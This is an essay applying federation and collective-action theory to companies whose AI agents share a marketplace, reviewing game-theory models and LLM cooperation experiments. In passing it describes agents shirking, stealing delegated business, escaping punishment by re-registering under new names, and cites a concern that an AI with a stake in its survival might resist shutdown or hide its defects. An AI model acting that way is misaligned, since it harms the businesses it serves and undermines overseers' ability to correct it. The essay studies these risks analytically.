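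*Institutional Structure and the Logic of Ongoing Collective Action* (Bendor and Mookherjee, 1987) developed the game that de Figueiredo and Weingast use, and uncertainty about who contributed is central to its findings. With perfect monitoring, members can solve much of the problem themselves through a trigger strategy, in which each cooperates only as long as the others do. When monitoring is uncertain, this strategy quickly loses value, and rewards and penalties from a center become more attractive by comparison. A center can investigate and fine one suspect while the others keep cooperating, whereas the trigger strategy punishes all ten companies for one company's lapse.

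The arrangement that did best in their model was much like a federation. Members reciprocated within small subgroups, where they could watch each other, and a center handled incentives for the whole. This was more stable than having no center, and it often produced more cooperation than a center alone. A later comment, *The Long-Run Advantages of Centralization for Collective Action*, corrected an error in the mathematics and found a stronger case for central control, because headquarters can detect and replace weak members over time. That advantage applies more to a firm than to a union of states, which can hardly replace a member. A marketplace that can exclude companies is somewhere in between.

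### What an AI agent has to lose

In these models the discount factor can represent both patience and the chance of still being there next month. An owner may value next month's profits at 0.9 of this month's. But if its agent has only a one-in-four chance of surviving until then, and nobody else is accountable for what the agent does, the effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.25, or about 0.23, which is too low even for the group of nine.

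Some designers try to raise the discount factor directly. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes a ledger for long-lived personal agents that records how long an agent has served, how much memory it keeps and whether its owner has reset it. The ledger combines these into a score between 0 and 1, meant to measure how much of the agent's future payoff depends on its present identity. A reset reduces both the score and the discount factor to zero. The ledger can only influence an agent that already considers later payoffs when choosing its actions, and an agent built for a single task may not do so.

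*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats an agent's memory as part of its continuing identity, because memory carries commitments into later decisions. An agent that forgets a promise may break it without meaning to shirk. An agent that forgets who shirked last month cannot carry out a trigger strategy. A shared log can supply the record of who shirked, provided that agents consult it.

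Reputation lets strangers do some of the punishing, but only if it stays attached to the agent. Suppose the ten companies expel a shirker instead of ending the monitoring for everyone. An agent that can come back the next morning under a new name has gained 0.7 units and lost nothing, and it can do the same every month. However patient its owner is, the agent behaves like a member with a discount factor close to zero, because shirking no longer puts future profits at risk.

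*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models how free new names affect cooperation in a community. Players meet at random in a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn one point each, and everyone can look up the history of the name they are facing. In every period, a share *α* of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. If names are permanent, nearly everyone cooperates because players can punish whoever defected in the last period, but free new names let defectors escape this punishment. Threatening that everybody will defect forever after a single defection still works in theory, since a new name offers no protection from it, but one accidental defection would then permanently end cooperation across the whole community.

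A custom of treating newcomers worse at first does survive occasional mistakes. Veterans often defect against newcomers, who are expected to cooperate anyway, so players lose points by starting again under a new name. Honest newcomers lose points too. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with rare mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better than an average of 1 − *α*/(2 − *α*) points per period, where *α* is the chance that a player leaves in any period. If players stay for ten periods on average, the community loses about 5% of what full cooperation would bring, and if they stay for four, it loses 14%. Distrust of newcomers is therefore tolerable among long-lived agents, but it becomes more wasteful as their lives get shorter.

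An entry fee would also discourage name changes, but a fee high enough to deter rich players may keep poor ones out. Friedman and Resnick preferred an intermediary that gives each participant one irreplaceable name per community. With encryption, it can do this without learning which name belongs to whom. Players then refuse to cooperate with anyone who uses a replaceable name, and can handle the other punishments themselves. This very limited central authority may be all that some groups of companies need, as long as it can also stop one owner from registering a string of new subsidiaries.

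Permanent names are not always enough to keep members honest. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose reputation brings it more business as it improves, which gives the agent more to lose and also more to steal. The baseline agent earns a 6% fee on the business it handles and could steal 70% of that business. At a discount factor of 0.95, the fees on one unit of business per period are worth 1.2 units over the agent's lifetime, more than the 0.7 it could steal, so a growing reputation makes theft less tempting. At 0.9, the fees are worth only 0.6, so a growing reputation makes theft more tempting. This comparison leaves out deposits and assumes that reputation changes very slowly. It describes only how temptation changes with reputation, so honesty may still be more profitable at either discount factor.

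Agents can already build up reputations that their owners can abandon. Gatta and colleagues discuss ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain that gives agents public identities and records of customer feedback but does not tie an identity to a verified owner. They show that requiring a deposit, which an agent loses if it cheats, can reduce the temptation to cheat, though it also makes honest work more expensive.

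The agent itself could put up that deposit. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes legal entities called A-corps, which would have AI managers and hold property that courts could seize. Because AI systems need resources to achieve their goals, the managers would have reason to guard the entity's assets and keep its conduct coherent. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) raises a serious objection to this whole approach. Most deployed systems have no lasting interest in their own survival, and one that acquired such an interest might resist shutdown or hide its defects to keep its position.

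It seems safer for the owner to bear the loss. A company already has property, a legal identity and future business to lose, and its agents don't need to care about any of these. But the threat of loss works only if a company that wants to comply can get its agents to comply.

### Why a strong founder shares power

States that unite also need partners that can carry out what they agree to. *Structuring the State* (2006), by the political scientist Daniel Ziblatt, compares the nineteenth-century unifications of Italy, led by Piedmont, and Germany, led by Prussia. Both Piedmont and Prussia were monarchies that expanded through war and diplomacy, and they completed unification within about a decade of each other. But Prussia shared power with the other German states, while Piedmont absorbed its neighbors.

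Germany became a federation and Italy a unitary state, even though Prussia was stronger within Germany than Piedmont was within Italy. Prussia had about three fifths of the new Germany's people and by far its strongest army, whereas Piedmont had roughly a fifth of Italy's people and needed French help to defeat Austria. So founders do not share power only when they are too weak to impose their will. Ziblatt also rejects the explanation that Italians were more united in culture or more attached to central government. Italy's regions differed greatly, and Piedmont's prime minister, Camillo di Cavour, had agreed with Napoleon III in 1858 on a plan for an Italian confederation.

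Ziblatt's explanation is the condition of the states that the founders wanted to bring in. Most of the German states had constitutions, parliaments and officials who could collect taxes, raise troops and keep order. Prussia could make an agreement with these governments, expect them to carry it out, and avoid the work of governing their territory itself. Bavaria even kept command of its own army in peacetime.

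The Italian states outside Piedmont had no working parliaments in the 1850s, and their administrations were generally much weaker than Piedmont's. Several rulers fled in 1859, and the Kingdom of the Two Sicilies collapsed the next year when Garibaldi invaded with a small volunteer force. This left Piedmont with no negotiating partner that could have kept order or delivered revenue, so it extended its own laws and sent its own officials. The Italian parliament considered a proposal for self-governing regions in 1861 but did not adopt it.

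Ziblatt concludes that federation requires members that can govern their own territory and deliver what the union needs from them. Two countries are a small basis for a general rule, and Germany itself is a partial exception. Prussia annexed Hanover in 1866, although Hanover had a functioning government. Hanover had sided with Austria in that year's war and lay between Prussia's eastern and western provinces. A capable government evidently makes a state worth bargaining with but does not protect it from a neighbor that prefers conquest. Ziblatt's argument still adds to Riker's conditions, because a founder may be willing to offer a bargain but find no one able to keep it.

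### Whether deployers can govern their agents

The equivalent test for a deployer is whether it can make its own agents comply. Suppose the ten companies create a center, which then lowers the limit on how often agents may query the fraud monitor. A capable member would know which agents are running in its name, change their limits, check that the change has taken effect and stop any agent that ignores it. It could also show the other members that it had done this.

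An agent with good intentions and an advanced model can still fail to follow rules reliably. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, or success under given conditions, from reliability, or repeated success. An agent may follow a rule in a demonstration but break it when its instructions are slightly reworded, or lose track of it during a long task. Such errors are easiest to catch in software, where programs can test the results. In fields such as law, a qualified person has to check the work, so a company may not find out for some time that its agents are breaking a rule.

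If Ziblatt's reasoning carries over, companies that cannot control their agents would end up in a more centralized union. A large marketplace owner that cannot rely on companies to restrain their agents has good reason to control the agents itself, much as Piedmont sent officials to Naples. Companies that want to keep their own authority should therefore invest in controlling their agents before they negotiate a charter. Control over its agents would not make a company a reliable member, because it could use that control to shirk more effectively, but it would at least be clear whom to punish.

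### How large a union should be

Even capable members may not all belong in the same union. A larger population can spread the cost of an army or a court system over more taxpayers, but it also tends to have more varied needs, so a common policy suits each group less well. Economists have described this trade-off, most fully in Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore's *The Size of Nations* (2003).

A fraud monitor might have a fixed cost of 12 units a month, which the member companies split equally. Each additional company brings its own line of business, and adjusting the common rules to it costs every other member 0.12 units a month. With five members, each pays 2.88 units a month in total. With ten, this falls to 2.28, but with 20 it is back at 2.88, because the added cost of ill-fitting rules cancels the savings from splitting the fixed cost among more members.

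A federation can ease this trade-off by making common rules only where they save the most. If the ten companies standardize their fraud reports and leave everything else to each member, the cost of an additional company might fall from 0.12 to 0.03 units. The best size would then be 20 members, at a cost of 1.17 units each. Among companies that run agents, an identity registry could probably serve a very large union, since a bank and a freight company need much the same thing from it. They would have more trouble agreeing on how long an agent's offer should stay open, or when its owner may cancel a deal.

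## Whether AI agents accept a common authority when offered one

A central authority can be worth having and still never form, because its members must first agree to it. Each member may hope to stay free while the others accept it. There are only a few dozen federations in history from which to learn when members agree, but researchers can offer AI agents a common authority thousands of times and count how often they accept.

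In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several such offers using six models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning (the working-out some models do before they answer) and one without. They instructed every agent to maximize its own points.

The agents played four games. The first two were the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In the third, an investor decides whether to hand over money while a partner decides whether to share the returns. In the fourth, the traveler's dilemma, two sellers can each gain by slightly undercutting the other, which drives both prices to the minimum. In every game, all players do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects, but self-interested reasoning about a single round leads them to defect.

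Without any added arrangements, the newer models nearly always defected, while GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in three of the four games. Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that could make cooperation worthwhile. Repetition and reputation need no authority, but mediators and contracts need something to carry out what the agents have agreed.

### Handing a decision to a mediator

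A mediator in this experiment is a simple program that chooses a move for every player that delegates to it. Each agent first proposes a plan stating what the mediator will do for each possible number of delegating players. The agents then mark every plan they approve of. The plan with the most approvals wins, and a random draw settles ties. Finally, each agent either delegates or chooses its own move.

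In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn two points each and two defectors earn one each. If only one player defects, it earns three points and the other earns none. Suppose the winning plan is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. A player then earns the following:

| Own choice | The other delegates | The other cooperates alone | The other defects alone |
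|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate alone | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect alone | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than either alternative, and it is better than both if the other player also delegates. Mutual delegation is therefore an equilibrium. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium too, because a player gains nothing by being the only one to delegate.

The plan works only because it includes a threat to defect. If the mediator always cooperated on behalf of players that delegated, a player could refuse to delegate, defect, and earn three points by exploiting one that had delegated.

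A mediator could also solve the problem of the ten companies with a shared fraud monitor. It would pay one unit for each company if all ten delegated, and nothing otherwise. A company that delegates along with the others gains two units, while one that refuses gains nothing because its refusal ends the monitoring that same month. The immediate penalty means this works even if the companies are impatient. But if even one company refuses, or one agent is confused, all ten are left without protection.

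A contract lets players choose their own moves but attaches payments to those moves. If both players in the prisoner's dilemma sign a contract that makes a defector pay the other player two points, defecting earns one point and cooperating earns two, whatever the other player does. The contract takes effect only if every player signs, and software in the experiment then collects the payments automatically. Governments that form a union have no such automatic system, so they have to create a central authority to collect payments.

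### What the agents accepted and what they gained

Tewolde and colleagues had the six models play in every possible combination and measured how much of the gain from cooperation the players achieved under each arrangement. In the table, 0% means the players earned what they would if everyone defected, and 100% means they earned what they would if everyone cooperated.

| Arrangement | All six models | After less successful models are replaced |
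|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 23% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record only | 32% | Not calculated |
| Repetition with the same partners | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more. The simulation reused scores from the games already played, so no model learned to cooperate. It shows which models would spread if users cared only about earnings. The few remaining cooperators disappear when there is no arrangement. With a mediator, the models that lose users are mainly those like GPT-4o, which secured only 24% of the gain when it played in the original mix.

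Repetition does almost as well as the other two arrangements in this column, though it involves no authority. Agents outside such games have also cooperated without an authority. In August 2026 METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, found that agents at OpenAI had pooled their effort with no charter.

The advantage of an authority is clearer in the three-player public goods game, which most resembles the fraud monitor. Agents secured 88% of the gain with contracts, 47% with mediators and only 33% with repetition. De Figueiredo and Weingast's formula implies that threats alone can sustain cooperation in this game if the discount factor is at least 0.5. The chance of another round, which serves as the discount factor, was 0.8, so the agents could have sustained cooperation without an authority, but they mostly did not.

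Records of past conduct helped surprisingly little. The agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history yet, and adding records of the partner's earlier partners made the problem worse. A shared log can support a reputation system only if agents respond sensibly to its contents.

The agents were fairly good at designing an authority. In the prisoner's dilemma and the investment game, 80% to 89% of the mediator plans made mutual delegation an equilibrium. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games, where GPT-4o and one other model often proposed plans that failed. In the public goods game, 94% of contracts made cooperation the best choice regardless of what the others did. One good designer was often enough, since the group needs only one winning plan.

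In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time. All players then signed the winning contract even more often. Delegation to the winning mediator was less reliable, because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not consistently delegate. GPT-4o sometimes wrote that delegating was the best move but then chose at random, to remain unpredictable.

Tewolde and colleagues had another model classify the agents' written reasons. The most common were the agents' own payoff and how rational opponents would likely play. The agents apparently accepted authority because it was in their interest, as Riker assumed politicians do.

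But these mediators are much safer than any government. The software executes exactly the plan that all players have read, so it cannot favor one player, expand its powers or use a delegated move for its own purposes. Delegating also carries no penalty and lasts for one game, or for one round if the players meet again. The high acceptance rates are therefore evidence that agents will adopt an automatic rule they helped to choose, but they are little evidence of whether the same agents would accept a center that could later decide matters its members had not foreseen.

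### Joining a group that can punish

Members can also enforce the rules themselves. A sanctioning institution is a group whose rules allow members or an official to punish or reward conduct. In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach studied whether people would choose to join one. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted their experiment for AI agents.

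Seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first chooses between a sanctioning institution and one without sanctions. It then receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to its institution's common pool. The experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally among that institution's members. Members of the sanctioning institution can then spend up to 20 more tokens rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment takes away three. Agents see what others did in recent rounds, but under new numbers each time, so they cannot punish a particular agent for what it did in earlier rounds.

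If all seven agents are in the same institution, one that withholds its 20 tokens loses only 4.6 of them in returns from the pool, for a net gain of 15.4. If each of the other six spends one token to punish it, it loses 18, so punishment can deter shirking for only six tokens. But enforcement is itself a public goods game, because each punisher does better by keeping its token and letting the others punish. If just one does so, the penalty falls to 15 and shirking is profitable again.

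An agent earns 52 tokens per round if everyone contributes everything, and 40 if nobody contributes or punishes. The models differed greatly in how close they came to 52.

| Model | Chose the sanctioning institution | Average contribution | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 41.4 |
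| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 70.5% | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 42.9% | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 39.8 |

The first four models answer without extended reasoning, and none of their agents contributed five tokens or fewer in any round. Among the reasoning models, o1-mini contributed five tokens or fewer 69% of the time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran most models five times but could afford only one run each of o1-preview and o3-mini with high reasoning, so those two results are less certain.

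Agents that accepted the authority did not always contribute much. At medium reasoning, o3-mini always joined but contributed only about half its tokens, and it earned barely more than if nobody had cooperated. At high reasoning, it earned less than if nobody had cooperated, so members of such a group would have been better off with no common institution. Its contributions at high reasoning should have raised its earnings to about 47.5 tokens per round, so punishment must have reduced them by more than ten.

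The agents' explanations give some idea of why they stayed out. In one round, o1-mini noted that the institution without sanctions had no way to encourage cooperation, and decided to contribute nothing. It could as easily have decided to join the one with sanctions. Agents also mentioned wanting to keep things simple much more often in groups where cooperation collapsed than in groups where it grew.

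Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that training models to reason may make them less cooperative. But Tewolde and colleagues later found that newer models without reasoning defected too, so the difference in cooperation may be partly between older and newer models.

### How people choose

Most people in the 2006 experiment began in the institution without sanctions. They moved as they saw cooperation fail there and succeed in the one with sanctions, which 92.9% had joined by the end. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that participants made an average contribution of 18.3 tokens, close to that of Llama-3.3-70B.

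The groups reached similar totals in different ways. Llama-3.3-70B chose the institution without sanctions in only two of its 525 decisions, so it can't have learned from experience that sanctions were useful. People also handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward, whereas every model gave more rewards than punishments, and GPT-4o almost never punished. Rewards are pleasant for a group that already cooperates, since they only move tokens between members, but it is less clear that they would stop a determined shirker.

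This design also makes joining easier than it would be for many real unions, because each institution benefits only its own members. A shared fraud monitor, for example, cannot easily keep outsiders from benefiting. Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl studied the harder case, where outsiders also benefit from members' contributions, in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009). Participants in their experiments could join an organization that would make its members contribute, and those who joined then voted on whether to establish it.

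In theory, a partial organization can be stable. If only four of the ten companies join a center and pay for the monitor, each gains 0.2 units a month. None wants to leave, because with three members the monitor would not be worth its cost. The six outsiders each gain 1.2 units without paying anything. Kosfeld and colleagues found that people mostly refused such arrangements and established the organization only when everyone had joined. An offer of common authority may therefore fail even when it would benefit those who accept it, because they resent or distrust those who stay out. The experiments with AI agents did not test this, since contracts required every agent to sign and outsiders could not share in the sanctioning institution's pool.

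### When punishment made agents contribute less

The power to punish does not always help those who accept it. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, placed agents in groups of four for ten rounds and gave each agent 20 tokens per round. Each token put in the common pot returned 0.4 tokens to every member. In one version, agents could also pay one token to take three from another member. They could not choose whether to be in a group with punishment.

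In the human experiments that Teo used for comparison, punishment raised last-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. Among the agents, it lowered contributions at all six model sizes, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. The agents had less shirking to correct, since they contributed between 8 and 15.6 tokens in the last round without punishment, but they still had room to contribute more.

Part of the problem was that, at three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. Some people also punish high contributors, often to get back at those who punished them, but the agents showed almost no sign of retaliation. At two of these sizes, the pattern was already strong in the first round, before any agent had been punished. The largest model mostly punished low contributors, but its contributions still fell slightly.

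Teo repeated the test with the words "deduction", "fee" and "points" in place of "punishment". No word consistently produced higher contributions, so Teo blamed the economic cost of the sanction instead. That explanation is plausible but untested, because the cost was the same in every version. Agents may also have contributed less because contributors were the ones being punished.

The study has other weaknesses. Teo used only Qwen 2.5 models with at most 32 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. The pattern of punishment changed with the wording, and the software counted any answer it could not read as a decision not to punish. Teo gives no margin of error for the drop in contributions, so the smallest changes may be noise. The results give reason to doubt that punishment will work among agents as it does among people, but they don't show that it fails with capable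 models.

### Why the results differ

GPT-4o joined the sanctioning institution 97.5% of the time in one experiment, but in another it was the model least able to benefit from a mediator, so a fixed attitude to authority cannot explain both results.

The instructions may explain part of it. Tewolde and colleagues told agents to maximize their own points, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave no goal beyond asking for the best strategy. Huynh and colleagues had already found that telling agents to care only about their own final payoff can sharply reduce contributions. An agent with no stated goal may treat joining a rule-bound group as the respectable choice, while one told to maximize points has to work out whether joining will earn it more points. Tests with neutral instructions may therefore be a poor guide to how a company's agents will behave when told to make money.

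Some forms of enforcement also wasted more than others. Contracts only move points between players, and the mediators charged nothing, but each token spent on punishment destroys four: one from the punisher and three from the target. The agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning* could avoid this waste by using rewards instead, while Teo's agents could only punish.

The most important difference is probably who carries out the sanctions. A contract or a mediator applies its rule every time and to the right player. When enforcement is voluntary, an agent has to identify the shirker, decide that punishing it is worthwhile, and give up some of its own payoff to do so. Agents can fail at any of these steps, and those in Teo's study failed at the first. The small models there may have been especially prone to such mistakes, so the effect of automatic enforcement is hard to separate from that of better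 models. A study could separate them by giving the same agents the same game and changing only whether the software or the members imposed the penalty.

If automatic enforcement is what makes a charter effective, companies should build fines or usage limits into the marketplace rather than rely on their agents to police each other.

### Agents that submitted to a single ruler

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that people without a government would live in constant conflict, and would escape it by submitting to a sovereign. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early simulation, tested whether nine GPT-3.5 agents would do the same. The agents could accept an authority with no limits on its power.

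Each agent started with some land and two units of food, and needed one unit of food a day. Every day it could farm, trade, make a gift or try to rob another agent. The target could fight back or concede. If it conceded, it became the robber's permanent subordinate, and the robber was supposed to protect it from others.

The agents often robbed each other at first. In the run that Dai and colleagues describe in detail, all of them had submitted to one ruler by day 21, and the same happened in all four runs with the standard settings. Across 85 runs, including many with altered settings, robbery fell from 39% of all actions before a single ruler emerged to 4% afterwards. Farming rose from 48% to 74% and trade from 13% to 23%, while no agent made a gift at any point.

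The prompts suggested much of this. They described the agents as self-centered and suspicious, and instructed them to rob if they ran short of food. According to the prompts, an agent that had never lost to a robber would not want to concede, but after many defeats resistance would no longer be the right choice. Once an agent had conceded, its instructions did not allow it to refuse its superior anything. Some of the peace that followed therefore came from a rule of the simulation rather than from the agents' decisions.

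The rules also favored a single ruler. When the head of one group conceded to the head of another, all its subordinates joined that group too, and no group could split. As long as heads occasionally conceded, the groups would keep merging until only one remained.

Whether and when the agents submitted still depended on their memory and on how the model chose its answers. Agents that could remember only the previous day took more than 90 days on average to unite, if they united at all, because they forgot their defeats. When Dai and colleagues restricted the model to its most probable answers, the agents only robbed and resisted, and they submitted late or never.

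Hobbes's sovereign is a different kind of authority from the center of a federation. The ruler in this simulation could take any amount of a subordinate's land or food. Subordinates still chose what to do each day, but they had no right to refuse the ruler anything and no way to leave.

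## How much power to give the center, and what leaving costs

The simulated agents that submitted to one ruler mostly stopped robbing each other, but they had no protection from the ruler. Members of a federation want a center that can stop shirking but can't exploit them. In *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia* (2007), de Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast describe two dilemmas: members shirk and the union falls apart if the center is too weak, and the center can overpower them if it is too strong. Solving one tends to make the other worse.

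An army that can defend all the members can also be used against any of them. Similarly, if the ten companies that share a fraud monitor let a center fine those that don't pay, the center could also fine companies that have paid, or keep the money and neglect the monitor.

### A center that collects and spends

De Figueiredo and Weingast add a center to their game. In each period, every member pays one unit to the center, shirks, or leaves for good. Each shirker has a probability *q* of getting caught and paying a fine *f*. The center spends *x* units per member on public goods and keeps the rest. As before, each unit spent is worth *θ* units to the members, so a member that pays gains *θx* − 1 per period.

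A shirker saves one unit and still enjoys the public goods, but it can expect to pay *qf* in fines. Members therefore prefer to pay if

*qf* > 1

The fine has to exceed 10 units if the center catches one shirker in ten, and 20 units if it catches one in twenty.

A member that leaves contributes nothing and receives nothing. Members are therefore willing to stay as long as *θx* is at least 1, which requires *x* to be at least 1/*θ*.

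The center could also cheat by keeping all the contributions. It would gain one unit per member, but everyone would then leave and it would never collect anything again. If it behaves, it keeps 1 − *x* per member in every period, which is worth (1 − *x*)/(1 − *δ*) in total. This is at least one unit only if *x* is no more than *δ*. Putting both limits together gives

1/*θ* ≤ *x* ≤ *δ*

For the ten companies, *θ* is 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the center can return between 0.33 and 0.9 units per company. At 0.33, each company breaks even. At 0.9, each gains 1.7 units a month (3 × 0.9 − 1), and the center keeps 0.1 units per company.

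The companies can't demand much more than that. At a return of 0.95, the center would keep 0.05 units per company each month, worth 0.5 in total, so a self-interested center would take the whole unit at once instead.

### What a charter adds

Every return between 0.33 and 0.9 can be an equilibrium. Suppose the center has always returned 0.5. Each company gains half a unit a month and would only lose that gain by leaving in protest, so the center has no reason to offer more.

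A charter can change this by stating in advance the return below which all members will leave. De Figueiredo and Weingast let the members vote on this trigger before the union begins. They all want the highest return that the center would keep paying, so they choose *x* = *δ*. Writing the number down helps because each member then knows when the others are supposed to leave, though it doesn't guarantee that they will.

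A higher return also makes the union more productive, because a unit the center spends is worth three units, while a unit it keeps is worth one. Together, the center and the companies gain 10 units a month at a return of 0.5 and 18 at a return of 0.9.

### When a center is worth having

An acceptable return exists only if 1/*θ* is at most *δ*, which means *θδ* must be at least 1. But under that condition, a group of any size can cooperate through threats alone if everyone can see who has paid. So in this model, a center cannot help a group cooperate when the members and the center are all too impatient. With a discount factor of 0.25, nine companies could maintain the monitor by themselves. A center with the same discount factor would return at most 0.25 units per company, less than the minimum of 0.33 that the companies would need.

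A center can even leave patient companies worse off. If threats alone work, each company gains two units a month, compared with 1.7 under a center. The center would have to raise *θ* from 3 to at least 3.33 to make up the difference. It might do so by spotting fraud that shows up only in the combined records of all ten companies.

The other good reason to have a center is that it may detect or punish shirking better than the companies can. When the companies catch only one shirker in a hundred, the trigger strategy requires a discount factor of 0.97. A center that caught the same share could fine each one just over 100 units, and a discount factor of 0.33 would be enough. It could also investigate and catch more shirkers, which would allow smaller fines.

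De Figueiredo and Weingast assume that the center and the members are equally patient. If they aren't, only the center's discount factor limits what it will return, because members respond to a fine they pay in the same period. A marketplace that expects to operate for years could therefore discipline AI agents that exist for one task, as long as it can collect their fines.

### What leaving costs, and who collects

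We have assumed so far that a member that leaves loses only the benefits of membership. An exit cost is anything else it loses by leaving. For example, a seceding state may face a war, or have to make concessions to the center to avoid one.

In the model, a member that leaves pays an exit cost *c* to the center. It will now tolerate a bad bargain as long as staying costs it less than leaving, which lowers the smallest acceptable return to (1 − *c*(1 − *δ*))/*θ*. The center also has less to fear from a mass departure. If it takes everything today, it gains one unit per member now and *c* from each in the next period. The highest return that it will keep paying is therefore

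*x* = 1 − (1 − *δ*)(1 + *δc*)

Suppose each of the ten companies loses five units if it leaves. The center could then gain 5.5 units per company by cheating, instead of one unit. The table shows how the outcome depends on who receives the five units a company loses by leaving.

| Exit cost | Who receives it | Lowest return at which companies stay | Highest return the center will keep paying | Monthly gain per company at that return |
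|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.33 | 0.90 | 1.70 |
| 5 | Nobody | 0.17 | 0.90 | 1.70 |
| 5 | Half goes to the center | 0.17 | 0.68 | 1.03 |
| 5 | The center | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

When the center receives the full exit cost, the companies lose about four fifths of their gain, even though none of them ever leaves. Above an exit cost of about 6.3 units, the union would not be worth joining even with the best return.

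If nobody receives the exit cost, the center gains nothing from driving members out, and members can still demand a return of 0.9. De Figueiredo and Weingast's example is a secession that ends in a stalemated civil war. But the exit cost still makes bad outcomes possible. At a return of 0.17, each company would lose half a unit a month and still stay, because those losses add up to no more than the five units it would lose by leaving. Once the exit cost reaches 10, a company would rather contribute one unit a month forever and get nothing back than leave, so it can't credibly threaten to leave.

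### Deposits, lock-in and reputation

Companies that run agents could face similar exit costs, such as losing a deposit. Gatta and colleagues showed that deposits can reduce the temptation to cheat. If the center keeps the deposit of every company that leaves, a deposit of five units gives the result in the last row of the table. The charter could avoid this by returning deposits to companies that leave without unpaid fines.

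The center may still need deposits to collect those fines, and whether they work depends on who gets the money when an honest company leaves. Suppose the center catches one shirker in twenty and charges a little over 20 units. At a return of 0.9, a company's future membership is worth 15.3 units from next month on, so a company it caught would rather leave than pay. If leaving also meant losing a five-unit deposit to a third party, the company would lose slightly less by paying the fine. But if the center kept the deposits of everyone who left, the return would fall to 0.45 and future membership would be worth only 3.15 units. A company would then leave rather than pay any fine above about 8.2 units.

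Fines create a similar temptation. In De Figueiredo and Weingast's model, the center receives the fines, so it would like to fine everyone. The members prevent this by refusing to pay if the center ever fines someone who was not exposed as a shirker. This works because they all see the same list of exposed shirkers. Companies could use a shared log as the list, but the center shouldn't be the only one able to write to it. The charter could also send the fines to someone other than the center.

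Lock-in is harder to control. A company may build its agents around a marketplace's software and have to rebuild them if it moves. The center doesn't receive the money spent on rebuilding, but it may gain if it can take over the departing company's customers. Lock-in also tends to grow, so a company that could leave cheaply in its first month might be unable to afford it two years later. In the model, by contrast, members know their exit costs before they join. Common data formats would help keep the cost of moving down.

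A company that leaves may also have to start again as a newcomer if the center keeps the record of its past dealings. Portable records would make leaving easier, but they would have to include the bad entries too, or shirkers would move on to escape them.

### Why members might want exit to be costly

There is also a case for making a union hard to leave. In *Valuing Exit Options*, Bednar (2006) models a union whose members enforce the rules by retaliating against each other, for example with trade barriers. Retaliation hurts everyone, so a member that can leave may do so rather than endure it.

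Suppose a union is worth 17 units to each member in normal times, but only 8 at the start of a period of retaliation. If independence is worth 5, everyone stays and the threat of retaliation works. If independence is worth 10, members would leave as soon as retaliation began, so they have to agree on a milder form. This deters less shirking, so the union is worth less than 17 even in normal times. If independence is worth 14, there may be no retaliation that is both harsh enough to deter shirking and mild enough to keep members in. In that case the union fails, and each member gets 14 units instead of 17.

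Bednar concludes that when a well-functioning union is better than independence, members should set exit costs as high as possible. De Figueiredo and Weingast's model seems to imply the opposite. The models differ in what enforces the rules. Bednar treats the center as another government that may or may not comply, and nobody can pocket the members' contributions, so exit costs only strengthen discipline. In De Figueiredo and Weingast's model, fines fall only on the shirker, so other members have no punishment to endure, and an exit cost that goes to the center mainly increases its share.

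Both effects would probably occur in a real union. Ideally, leaving would be hard for a member trying to escape a penalty and easy for a member leaving because the center had broken the charter. But someone has to decide which has happened, and if the center decided, it would be judging its own conduct. The companies would need an arbitrator that the center neither appoints nor pays.

### How much power to grant

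Members of a new union must also decide how powerful the center should be. De Figueiredo and Weingast represent its power by a number *z*. A more powerful center makes each contribution more productive, with diminishing returns, but it also increases what a member loses by leaving, at an increasing rate. A member's best choice of *z* is the point at which the productivity gain from a little more power would equal the added loss from leaving.

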